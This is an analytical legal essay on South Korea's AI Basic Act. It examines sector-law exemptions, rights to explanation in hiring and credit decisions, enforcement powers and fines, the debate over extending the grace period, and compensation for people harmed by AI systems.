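The bill also conflicts with the Strategy Committee's decision in November to amend existing laws before writing new ones. Its sponsors could move the rights to explanation and review into the AI Basic Act or the law on public bodies. Using the law on public bodies would be simpler, because it already applies to organisations that use AI, whereas the AI Basic Act would first need a new definition of who must answer the claimant.

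## Sector laws that replace or add to the duties

Companies that build AI into medical devices or nuclear plants already had to satisfy a safety regulator before the AI Basic Act existed. Article 34(3) is meant to spare them from doing the same work twice. An operator that takes equivalent measures, as the decree prescribes, counts as having taken the measures in Article 34(1). Other laws add to the Act by giving job applicants and borrowers rights against the employer or bank, which has no duties to them under the Act if it is only a user.

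### Products the decree exempts

Article 27(5) of the decree and its first schedule apply this rule to digital medical products, nuclear power facilities, self-driving cars and autonomous ships. According to Park, operators that comply with the relevant sector law are exempt from all or part of the operator duties. Because the exemption can be partial, an operator should check the schedule's entry for its product before dropping any measure.

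The last two columns of this table compare the main sector laws with Article 34. The overlaps they show are inferences, and the schedule determines what an operator may leave out.

| Product | Main sector law | Measures it comes closest to replacing | Measures most likely to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital medical products | Digital Medical Products Act | Risk management, testing, records | Explanation of results and training data |
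| Nuclear power facilities | Nuclear Safety Act | Risk management, human oversight, records | Explanation of the AI's criteria and training data |
| Self-driving cars | Autonomous vehicle and motor vehicle laws | Risk management, safety testing | Explanation, parts of user protection |
| Autonomous ships | Autonomous ship law | Risk assessment for trial voyages | Explanation, user protection, long-term records |

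These laws provide very different levels of assurance that an AI system is safe. The Nuclear Safety Act requires a licence for each plant and for the individuals who run its reactor. The autonomous ship law, in force since January 2025, is mainly meant to promote a new industry. It allows trials in designated waters with exemptions from some ordinary rules on ship safety and crews, so complying with it is weaker evidence of safety than complying with the Nuclear Safety Act.

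The nuclear exemption may also fail to cover the company that has the duties. The power company holds the plant's licence, but if it buys its AI, it is a user under the Act. The vendor has the operator duties, but Article 34(3) refers to measures that the operator itself has taken. A vendor could point to the quality checks it passes as a supplier, but probably not to its customer's licence. This is less of a problem for medical devices, because the manufacturer that seeks approval has usually also developed the AI.

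The exemption covers only Article 34(1). The operator must still review whether its system is high-impact, notify users, and try to assess the effects on fundamental rights.

The four exempt products do not include lending or hiring software. The Ministry of Science and ICT's press release *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the financial and privacy regulators among the bodies the ministry consulted about overlapping duties. But a vendor of high-impact loan software gets no exemption, even if it has already documented the same risks for a financial regulator's check. It can reuse those documents, but it still has to complete every measure.

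### An implanted heart device

According to Park, the determination guideline limits the medical device item to the highest of four risk classes. This limit excludes most software that reads medical scans. It would also exclude software that doses insulin, unless the software is in the top class or counts as a health service in which doctors cannot actively intervene.

Suppose the medical regulator puts an implanted defibrillator in the top class, and the device's AI decides within seconds when to shock the patient's heart. A doctor cannot review that decision in time, so the device is high-impact.

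#### What the medical regulator requires

The Digital Medical Products Act took effect on 24 January 2025. Shin & Kim explain that the older medical device law could not adequately regulate products that use AI, robotics or virtual reality. The new law covers digital medical devices, medicines combined with digital technology, and digital products that support health.

The manufacturer needs permission to operate and approval for the defibrillator. The draft rules under the Digital Medical Products Act base a device's class on its purpose and potential to cause harm. They also set standards for the manufacturer's facilities, quality management and security, specify its quality manager's qualifications, and regulate changes to an approved product. A company that retrains its model may therefore have to return to the regulator, whereas Article 33 of the AI Basic Act does not mention updates.

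The regulator, the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety, issued one new guideline on digital devices on 7 May 2025 and revised five others, including one on AI devices, according to Shin & Kim's *식약처, 디지털의료기기 관련 가이드라인 6종 제개정* (2025). The guidelines standardise the application documents, give more examples, and include a flowchart for deciding whether a product counts as a digital medical device.

Another guideline, from January 2025, covers generative AI in medical devices. Shin & Kim report that it sets safety and effectiveness criteria that account for problems such as biased data and inaccurate output. It has separate criteria for applications that contain a medical foundation model (a large model that can serve many purposes) and those that use one without containing it. The guideline could apply if the manufacturer added a language model that wrote diagnostic reports from the patient's heart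 rhythms.

#### What the AI Basic Act adds

The manufacturer must record why the defibrillator is high-impact and tell users that it uses AI. The users are the hospital and probably the patient. A notice in the sales contract would reach only the hospital, so the manufacturer should also put one in the patient's information booklet.

The manufacturer should also try to assess the model's effects on rights, for example by checking whether it misses dangerous rhythms more often in women or in older patients. Tests for the medical regulator may already include these figures, but in the rights assessment a difference would be a matter of equality as well as accuracy.

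If the schedule leaves the explanation duty in place, the manufacturer must also explain the main criteria for delivering a shock and give an overview of the device's training data, as far as technically feasible. A cardiologist could use that information to judge whether the device suits a patient with an unusual heart condition.

For this manufacturer, the AI Basic Act adds a few documents to a much larger approval file. Neither the approval nor the extra documents settles who pays if the device gives a harmful shock. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Healthcare 2025*, write that it remains unresolved whether the doctor, the developer or the provider is responsible for harm from medical AI.

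### The right to question a fully automated decision

The Personal Information Protection Act places duties on the organisation that makes a decision about someone, whether or not it supplies AI to others. In the hiring example, Company C therefore has duties to the applicant, D.

Yang Seung-yeop (2025) writes in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* that Article 37-2 of that law guarantees people a right to consent and a right to know where AI is concerned. The right to know is the more useful of the two because the right to refuse has wide exceptions.

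Article 37-2 has applied since March 2024 to decisions that a completely automated system makes by processing personal information. It gives people several rights:

- **Explanation.** They can ask for the criteria behind the decision and how the system reached it.
- **Review of new information.** They can submit comments or further information and ask whether the organisation can take them into account.
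- **Refusal.** If the decision significantly affects their rights or duties, they can refuse it. The organisation must then stop applying the decision or have a person process the case again.

The right to refuse does not apply if the organisation based the decision on the person's consent, a legal requirement, or a contract or steps towards one. Job and loan applications usually involve consent or steps towards a contract, so most rejected applicants can ask for an explanation but cannot insist on a human decision.

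An organisation can also decline a request for a legitimate reason. Otherwise it normally has 30 days to respond. It must publish the criteria and procedures for its automated decisions in a form that people can easily check, so applicants have some chance to learn about the system before they apply.

#### When a person takes part

When the right took effect, the Personal Information Protection Commission explained the right's limits with an example from hiring. A rejection based on an AI interview alone is a fully automated decision, but a decision made by a hiring committee that has real authority and only consults the AI's results is not.

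The AI Basic Act's classification test makes a similar distinction, so review by one recruiter can exempt a tool from both sets of rules. D then has no right under Article 37-2 to an explanation of the score.

But the review has to be genuine. In the earlier example, nobody read the files of 900 rejected applicants, so those applicants have a good argument that no person took part in their rejection.

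DLA Piper lists another right to an explanation, in Article 3(2) of the AI Basic Act itself. It covers affected persons, including D, as far as an explanation is technically and reasonably possible. Article 3 sets out general principles and does not specify who must answer or how to make a request. DLA Piper's lists of the provisions the ministry can investigate and the failures it can fine also omit Article 3. D could cite Article 3(2) to support a request to C, but would have a stronger case under the privacy law.

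### Credit scores

Borrowers have a more specific right under Article 36-2 of the Credit Information Act, in force since August 2020. It covers automated assessments, in which a computer evaluates an individual without staff taking part. A borrower can ask a credit bureau or bank whether it used such an assessment. If it did, the borrower can ask for the result, the main criteria and an overview of the information behind it.

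The borrower can also submit favourable information. If the assessment used wrong or outdated information, the borrower can ask the bank or bureau to correct it and recalculate the result. For example, someone whose record still shows a loan they repaid last year could have the loan removed and get a new score.

This right has an important advantage over Article 37-2 because it depends on how the bank produced the assessment, not on who made the final decision. On that wording, a borrower can have a computer-generated score explained even if a loan officer signed the decision. The right also covers a model that a bank built for itself, which the AI Basic Act may not cover. Borrowers can also ask whether an automated assessment took place, so they do not have to know beforehand.

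Only individuals have this right, so a company that the bank refuses cannot use it. The bank or bureau can decline a request on certain grounds, such as when another law provides otherwise or complying would make it difficult to set up or maintain the transaction. Even a successful request for recalculation may only produce another automated score, because Article 36-2 gives no right to a human decision.

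Under Article 36 of the same law, a bank that refuses someone because of certain information from a credit bureau must identify that information on request. That may be more useful than an explanation of the scoring model if the problem is a mistaken entry in the bureau's files.

### Hiring law

Job applicants have no equivalent of Article 36-2. The Fair Hiring Procedure Act, which applies to workplaces with at least 30 employees, requires employers to tell applicants the outcome, but not to give reasons for a rejection or disclose that they used AI.

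Employers may not require applicants to provide information about their appearance, birthplace, marital status or wealth if it is irrelevant to the job. The rule dates from before AI video interviews were common and fits them poorly. An employer that never asks about appearance could still use a tool that draws conclusions from an applicant's face, and the applicant would find that hard to detect.

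Discrimination law gives D a stronger remedy in some cases. The Equal Employment Opportunity Act forbids sex discrimination in recruitment and puts the burden of proof on the employer in disputes under that law. A woman who suspects that a tool gave her a lower score because of her sex can complain to the Labour Relations Commission, a body that decides employment disputes. C could not defend itself merely by saying that the vendor designed the tool. But a rejected applicant rarely sees other applicants' results, so she may never have reason to suspect discrimination.

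### What the applicant and the borrower can demand today

| Situation | What the person can demand | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| The tool rejects D automatically | An explanation, and consideration of further information; a human decision only if none of the exceptions applies | Company C |
| A recruiter really decides after seeing D's score | The outcome, if C has at least 30 employees; a remedy for unlawful discrimination | Company C, or the body that hears the complaint |
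| The bank's system refuses the borrower automatically | The result, main criteria and underlying information; correction and recalculation | The bank or credit bureau |
| A loan officer decides after seeing an automated score | The same for the score, but not the officer's own reasoning | The bank or credit bureau |

D can also use the privacy law's general right of access to ask C for the personal information it holds, which may include the score. That right applies whether or not automation was involved, but D would learn little from a bare number such as 61 out of 100.

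These demands all go to C, not to the vendor, Company A. But A knows how the hiring tool works, and C may need an explanation from A before it can answer D. C should therefore secure A's help in the contract, since D might ask for more detail than the AI Basic Act entitles C to get from A.

A borrower has more legal protection than a job applicant, especially when a person makes the final decision. Being refused a loan and being refused a job can do comparable harm, but the National Assembly has written a specific rule only for automated credit assessment, not for hiring.

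### Guidance from other regulators

DLA Piper expects the privacy, communications and fair trade regulators to continue handling AI problems in their own fields. It also notes that existing duties on personal information, copyright and telecommunications still apply alongside the AI Basic Act.

The Personal Information Protection Commission published a guide in August 2025 on using personal information to develop and run generative AI. It covers a project from choosing a purpose to training and operation. The guide helps a vendor lawfully collect the CVs its tool learns from, but a system that complies with data rules can still rank applicants badly.

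In December 2025, the Financial Services Commission presented a plan to combine its AI guidelines for financial companies into one, with seven principles. One principle treats AI as an aid to staff, who remain responsible for decisions. If a bank follows this principle carefully, its loan tools may no longer count as high-impact, so sector guidance can narrow the application of the AI Basic Act even without an entry in the schedule.

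By contrast, Park reports that a January 2026 guideline from the communications regulator treats AI services as broadly subject to telecommunications law, including its user protection rules. A company offering a chatbot could therefore face user protection rules from two regulators. Park thinks the guideline applies telecommunications law too broadly. He cites a 2023 Supreme Court decision that cancelled sanctions against Facebook for rerouting traffic in a way that slowed its service for Korean users.

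He also says that the AI Basic Act may overlap or conflict with existing consumer laws on online sales and networks if it protects people who subscribe to AI services. Article 34(3) does little to prevent this, because the decree's list covers only four kinds of product.

### The framework of November 2026

The Strategy Committee had warned in its action plan that ministries were pursuing separate AI bills that could overlap or conflict with existing law. On 6 November 2026 it adopted a legislative framework, which 서울신문 describes as an attempt to prevent duplication and conflict between AI laws.

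김 reported for ZDNet Korea that members of the current Assembly had introduced or received 477 bills mentioning AI in the roughly 29 months to 19 October, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. The monthly average rose from about 3.5 to more than 16, though a bill that mentions AI does not necessarily regulate it.

박 (2026), in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*, sets out the framework's four directions:

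- build legislation around the AI Basic Act
- fill the gap in defence and national security
- make the rules more predictable for businesses
- respond at once when AI causes harm

The committee prefers amending existing laws, but it allows for new ones in defence and security and where industry needs them quickly, such as for AI data centres. For businesses, it prefers clarifying current standards to adding duties. But it says the government should legislate quickly if AI misuse creates a real danger to life, physical safety or fundamental rights that existing laws cannot easily address.

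The last two directions could conflict over hiring. A vendor could argue that a new right to an explanation would increase its burden, while applicants could argue that existing law fails to protect their rights. The framework gives ministries a reason to consider amending the Fair Hiring Procedure Act before writing a new law, but does not determine whether an amendment is justified.

The framework's effect also depends on who writes the bills. The committee plans to help ministries test their own proposals against the framework and to monitor whether they do. But the executive initiates only about 6 percent of Korea's primary laws, according to an OECD figure that Park cites, and the framework does not bind individual lawmakers. It may still affect some of their bills indirectly, because ministries often ask lawmakers to introduce proposals for them, which avoids procedures such as regulatory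 impact assessment.

### One general law or rules for each sector

Park favours sector rules because he objects to one set of duties for every field. A regulator that understands heart disease is better placed to judge a defibrillator than a ministry applying a general checklist. He would like the science ministry to write broad guidelines and other ministries to amend their own laws. He would also like the Strategy Committee to lead coordination between Korean ministries, which is relatively weak.

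In *통합적 접근의 명암*, a critique for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, Kim and Omaar (2025) praise the Act's measures to promote industry but argue that its reporting duties, including those for high-impact AI, create more paperwork than real accountability. The defibrillator example partly supports their argument, since the Act adds mostly documents to what the medical regulator already requires.

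The argument is much weaker for hiring. No regulator approves hiring tools before they are sold, so removing the general duties would leave vendors with no comparable obligation to manage risks or plan for human oversight. Park would rely on sector laws to protect people while a system is in use, but Korean hiring law is not yet ready to do this. The Assembly would need to strengthen that law before cutting the general duties, or applicants would have even less protection in the meantime.

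A general law also doesn't have to be about AI. Park quotes the Swiss government's policy, which prefers sector rules but keeps general ones for matters central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. Korea's privacy law already works this way, applying to employers, banks and hospitals alike. It gives D more than the AI Basic Act does because it puts the duty on the organisation that made the decision.

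That suggests Korea could sensibly let safety regulators set the technical requirements for reactors, vehicles and medical devices, and use the AI Basic Act to cover vendors in fields that have no such regulator. For decisions about people's rights, the Assembly could extend the approach of the Credit Information Act to hiring. D could then ask C whether a computer had scored the application and why the score was low, even if a recruiter had signed the rejection.

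## Investigations, orders, fines and the grace period

A job applicant has few rights against the vendor of a hiring tool under the AI Basic Act, but can report the vendor to the ministry. The minister can open an investigation under Article 40 on the basis of a report or complaint, and the Act does not limit complaints to users. Any sanctions are light. Most breaches carry no fine until a company has disobeyed an order, and the largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000). The ministry is refraining from using even these powers during the grace period, which employers want extended beyond January 2027.

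### How an investigation starts

The minister can also investigate a known or suspected breach without a complaint. This power, in Article 40, covers the labelling of AI output, the safety duties for the largest systems and the operator duties for high-impact AI. Shin & Kim group these under transparency, safety and reliability. Article 40 does not list the duty to give advance notice under Article 31(1), which has its own fine.

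The ministry may demand documents from the operator or send officials to its premises to examine its records. Korea's general law on administrative investigations normally gives a company seven days' written notice and limits repeat investigations of the same matter. In a high-impact case, officials would probably begin with the safety and trust document, since an operator that has none is already in breach.

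Businesses feared the investigation clause well before the Act took effect. In April 2025, The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* called it one of the Act's most controversial provisions and warned that a single investigation could cripple an AI startup. If a competitor filed a report, a company of ten people could spend weeks answering document requests. The government was considering exceptions in the decree, but the newspaper found no clear criteria for them.

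Exceptions for malicious or trivial reports would be sensible and would fit Article 40, which allows but does not require the minister to investigate. Broad exceptions would do more damage, because high-impact operators have no duty to report accidents to the ministry, and complaints are one of the few ways it can learn that a hiring or lending tool has gone wrong.

### Which breaches the ministry can fine at once

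If an investigation confirms a breach, the minister can order the operator to stop or correct it. Venture Square's startup guide, *The Basic AI Act*, explains that Article 43 allows a fine for disobeying such an order. Article 43 allows an immediate fine only for failing to give users advance notice or failing to appoint a local representative.

The ministry therefore cannot fine an operator merely for breaching Article 34. An operator with no risk management plan and nobody overseeing its system breaks the law from the first day of sale, but it pays no fine unless the ministry investigates, issues an order and finds that the operator has ignored the order.

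| Breach | Fine |
|---|---|
| No advance notice that a product uses high-impact or generative AI (Article 31(1)) | At once |
| No local representative (Article 36) | At once |
| No label on AI output (Article 31(2) and (3)) | Only after the operator disobeys an order |
| Missing safety measures for the largest systems (Article 32) | Only after the operator disobeys an order |
| Missing operator duties, including human oversight (Article 34) | Only after the operator disobeys an order |
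| No impact assessment (Article 35) | None |

Cooley lists refusing an inspection among the breaches that carry a fine, but Article 43 does not. However, the general law on administrative fines sets a penalty of up to 5 million won for companies that obstruct an inspection into a suspected fineable breach.

It seems odd that a vendor can be fined for omitting a one-sentence notice but not for leaving a water-treatment controller without an overseer. The usual justification for such a rule is that anyone can see whether a notice exists, while officials have to judge whether a plan is adequate. That is a good reason to warn rather than fine an operator whose plan is thin, but not an operator that never wrote one.

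At a parliamentary audit in October 2025, the lawmaker Hwang Jeonga proposed a similar rule for the whole Act, with a period for correcting breaches before any fine, The Asia Business Daily reported. Hwang cited an analysis by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). ITIF's report *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) urged the Assembly to fix "blunt regulatory triggers" that could misdirect oversight. Article 34 already works this way, so Hwang's proposal would mainly help companies that fail to give notice or appoint a representative.

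### A complaint about a hiring tool

Suppose a company sells a high-impact hiring tool without a risk management plan or a human overseer, and a rejected applicant complains in March 2027. If the grace period has ended by then, the ministry might request documents in April, visit in May and tell the company in June that it intends to issue an order. Under the Administrative Procedures Act, the company would normally have at least ten days to comment. If the order then gave the company three months to comply, it could do so by autumn and pay no fine, even if it had sold the tool without these measures since January 2026.

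If A ignored the order, it would face a fine of up to 30 million won, which is less than six days' sales for a tool that earns 2 billion won a year. The ministry could issue another order and fine A again, but the Act gives it no power to switch the tool off. The Act's only criminal provision, Article 42, covers people who leak or misuse official secrets.

Most vendors would probably obey an order to stop selling, because employers are unlikely to keep buying a product that the government has told its maker to withdraw. A vendor with little reputation to lose has much less reason to obey.

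A vendor may have a defence if it gave no notice because it wrongly concluded that its tool was not high-impact. The general law on administrative fines rules out a fine if the company acted without intent or negligence, or had good reason to think its conduct was lawful. The vendor's record of its advance review would be its best evidence. The vendor can also object to a fine within 60 days, which cancels the fine and sends the matter to a court.

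### The Korean maximum and the EU's

The EU's maximum fine for breaching its high-risk duties is €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two. At 1,700 won to the euro, €15 million is 25.5 billion won, or 850 times the Korean maximum.

For most Korean vendors, the gap between the Korean and EU maximum fines is much smaller than that ratio implies. Suppose a startup with an annual turnover of 2 billion won and a large company with 1 trillion won each sell a high-impact system without giving notice. Korea could fine each of them at most 30 million won. The EU maximum would be 60 million won for the startup, twice the Korean maximum, and 30 billion won for the large company, a thousand times the Korean maximum. Because the Korean maximum is 1.5 percent of the startup's turnover but 0.003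 percent of the large company's, it deters the companies least able to afford a compliance department and hardly deters large ones.

The comparison also makes the Korean law look stricter than it is. The EU maximum fine applies to breaches of a provider's main high-risk duties, including risk management and design for human oversight, whereas a Korean vendor that neglects the equivalent duties is not fined for the breach itself. However, no provider can incur this EU fine for a hiring tool now, because the EU duties do not apply yet.

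The Future of Privacy Forum lists lower penalties as one of the main differences between the two laws. Korea's AI Basic Act is still stricter than Japan's AI law, which Park notes relies on guidance instead of penalties. But it is more lenient than Korea's privacy law. In 2021 the privacy regulator imposed 103.3 million won in penalties on Scatter Lab, the startup behind the chatbot Lee Luda, for mishandling personal information. That is more than three times what the AI Basic Act allows for a single breach.

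### What the grace period suspends

In December 2025 the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised flexible enforcement and a temporary halt to fines (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). Operators have therefore had to comply since 22 January 2026, and the grace period only limits the consequences of not complying.

Law firms describe the grace period differently. Cooley mentions only fines and says the period lasts one year. Shin & Kim also include investigations and corrective orders, and say it lasts at least one year. Shin & Kim's version makes more sense, because an order under Article 40 has to follow an investigation.

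The ministry makes exceptions for deaths, human rights abuses and similarly serious cases. These exceptions suit railways and water plants, where accidents are hard to hide, but work poorly for hiring and lending. A tool that gives women lower scores may be violating the right to equality thousands of times a month, but each applicant sees only their own rejection. The ministry would usually have to investigate before it could tell that such a case was serious enough for an exception.

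No investigation under Article 40 had become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that operators are complying, because the ministry had already announced that it would hardly ever investigate. It also means nobody has tested how officials would judge a risk management plan or what they would accept as human oversight.

The grace period is ministry policy, not a provision of the Act, so the ministry can extend or end it without the Assembly's approval. Under the general law on fines, an agency can impose a fine up to five years after a breach ends, so the ministry might be able to fine companies in 2027 for breaches in 2026. A company would have a good case that it had relied on the ministry's public promise, but it could not use that argument for a breach that continued after the grace period ended.

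### Whether to extend it past January 2027

#### Employers and startups

Kim Si-so (2026) reported in the Electronic Times (*경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”*) that the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, had asked the government on 8 December for a longer grace period. The request was one of 169 regulatory reform proposals, 30 of them on AI and new industries, that the federation sent to a presidential committee on regulation and two other government offices.

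The federation argues that the government should not penalise companies under rules it has not settled. It considers the transparency standards unclear and the detailed rules on operator duties unfinished. An AI developer quoted in its report feared having to build a system to the current provisional standards and then rebuild it when they change.

The timetable partly supports this argument. The grace period is due to end in January 2027, but the ministry's revised guidelines may not appear until the middle of that year, as 서울신문 reported. A vendor could then be exposed to sanctions for about five months under criteria the ministry was about to replace.

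The argument is stronger for some duties than for others. A vendor that does not know whether human review takes its loan tool out of the high-impact class has a real problem, but a company with a generative chatbot does not need a revised guideline to tell customers that they are using AI. Because operators can correct a breach of Article 34 before any fine, ending the grace period would expose them mainly to the cost of an investigation, which is still serious for a small company with no lawyer.

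Kim Si-so cites a survey of 101 startups, presented at a National Assembly round table in January 2026, in which only 2 percent had drawn up a plan and were preparing to comply with the Act. This is probably the same survey that the Startup Alliance ran in December 2025. It shows that almost no startups were prepared at the start of the grace period. The case for extending the period depends on how many are prepared when it ends.

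#### Civil society and the Human Rights Commission

The main objection to extending the grace period is that the people whom AI may harm have had no say in it. The campaigners called for stronger duties, and the Human Rights Commission objected to postponing the Act, before the employers asked for more time. Their reasoning still applies to that request, because a duty that the ministry does not enforce helps a rejected borrower little more than one that has not taken effect.

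Campaigners can also point to harms that have already emerged in Korea. Those listed by Chang and colleagues include unstable, opaque and biased systems, the use of AI for surveillance, and hate speech and privacy violations by a chatbot. Campaigners could add that a company that has had two years since promulgation to prepare has a weaker case for leniency than it had in January 2026.

Their argument about what enforcement would achieve is weaker, because ending the grace period would put pressure on vendors but would not give applicants any new rights against employers.

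#### The ministry

The government had not announced a decision when Kim Si-so wrote. The ministry had earlier insisted that the duties should start on time, but it always described the grace period as lasting at least a year, which leaves room for an extension. When the Act took effect, the ministry described it in a press release, which Park quotes, as "minimum necessary regulation" that focuses on promoting industry. Park adds that ministry officials have informally implied that they accepted the regulatory parts because activists and progressive lawmakers would not have supported the bill without them. If that is their view, the ministry has little reason to end the grace period quickly.

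A general extension would be hard to justify for the notice duty, which is cheap to comply with and has hardly changed. For the operator duties, the ministry could instead hold off investigations for a fixed period, say three months, after the revised guidelines appear. That would address the employers' complaint about rebuilding systems twice. It would also give the ministry more reason to finish the guidelines than another open-ended year would.

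### The ministry's work on an amendment

The ministry had planned to pursue its amendment in the last quarter of 2026. On 16 November, the government said it would supplement the Act to support innovation by companies, according to a ZDNet Korea headline that day. This emphasis suggests clearer or lighter duties for businesses more than new rights for affected persons.

An amendment would not settle the dispute over the grace period in time. Even a bill that the ministry introduced in December would have to pass the science and ICT committee, the legislation committee and the plenary, and companies would then need time to prepare. The Assembly can move quickly on changes that few people oppose, such as the October 2026 amendment on sharing training data, but redefining who owes duties to whom would divide vendors, employers and civil society groups.

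The committee may also have little attention to spare. It oversees broadcasting as well as technology, and Park argues that fights over the state-owned broadcasters regularly crowd out technical bills. Eleven of its twenty members are former journalists, and only three have a background in science or technology. Park says this lack of expertise already caused drafting errors in the original Act, including overlapping rules on synthetic content.

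Lawmakers have meanwhile kept filing their own bills. Besides the bills on AI agents and staff management, 안 describes one by Kim Woo-young that would exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from the labelling duty. Another would add children and teenagers to the groups vulnerable with respect to AI. None of the bills 안 describes would raise the fines or let the ministry fine a breach of Article 34 directly. An Assembly official told 안 that the committee would consider the views of both industry and users.

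### Compensation for people harmed

Fines go to the state, so even vigorous enforcement would not compensate a rejected applicant or an injured patient. None of the Act's article headings, as listed by KLRI, is about compensation or liability. Jeong Jun-hwa, the National Assembly researcher, told the November seminar that the Act does not deal adequately with redress and damages, and that lawmakers should discuss how to connect it with existing compensation law and insurance, 김 reported.

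Lawmakers have considered a separate law before. The *Bill on Artificial Intelligence Liability* (2023), introduced in February 2023 and published in translation by Digital Policy Alert, included user protection and dispute mediation. It lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in 2024.

People harmed by AI must therefore use general law, which serves some of them much better than others. Under the Product Liability Act, the maker of a defective product must pay for deaths, injuries and damage to other property even if the victim cannot prove negligence. The Act defines a product as manufactured or processed movable property, which includes an implanted defibrillator and the software inside it, but probably not a hiring tool that employers use over the internet.

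D would have to sue under the Civil Act and prove that somebody was negligent and that this caused a loss. Suppose the tool wrongly rejected D for a job paying 40 million won a year, and a fair process would have left D as one of 20 equally strong candidates. Even if a court valued the lost chance at a twentieth of the first year's pay, D would receive 2 million won, which might not cover a lawyer's fees.

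The operator duties could help D indirectly. A missing risk management plan, or a ministry order to write one, would be useful evidence of negligence. But the vendor keeps the full documents and publishes only parts of them, so D might need a court order to see the rest. The grace period makes evidence harder to get, because if the ministry does not investigate, victims have no findings to rely on.

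Korea's privacy law offers a better model for decisions about people. If an organisation breaks that law and harms someone, it must pay damages unless it can prove that it did not act intentionally or negligently. A similar rule in the AI Basic Act would move the burden of proof to the party that has the logs. The Assembly would still have to decide whether that party was the vendor or the employer, because the definitions of operator and user are unresolved.

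Insurance would be more useful for physical injuries than for harms such as the loss of a job interview, which insurers would find much harder to price. Under Korean motor law, an insurer first compensates the victim of a self-driving car accident and can then recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. The victim does not have to wait for engineers to determine whether the sensor, the model or an update caused it. The Assembly could require similar cover for water-treatment controllers or medical devices, where insurers can estimate the cost of an injury.

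The EU has not solved that problem either. The European Commission abandoned its proposal for an AI liability directive in 2025. A revised product liability directive expressly includes software and applies to products sold from December 2026, but it provides compensation only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It would help the heart patient, but the rejected applicant would have to rely on national law.
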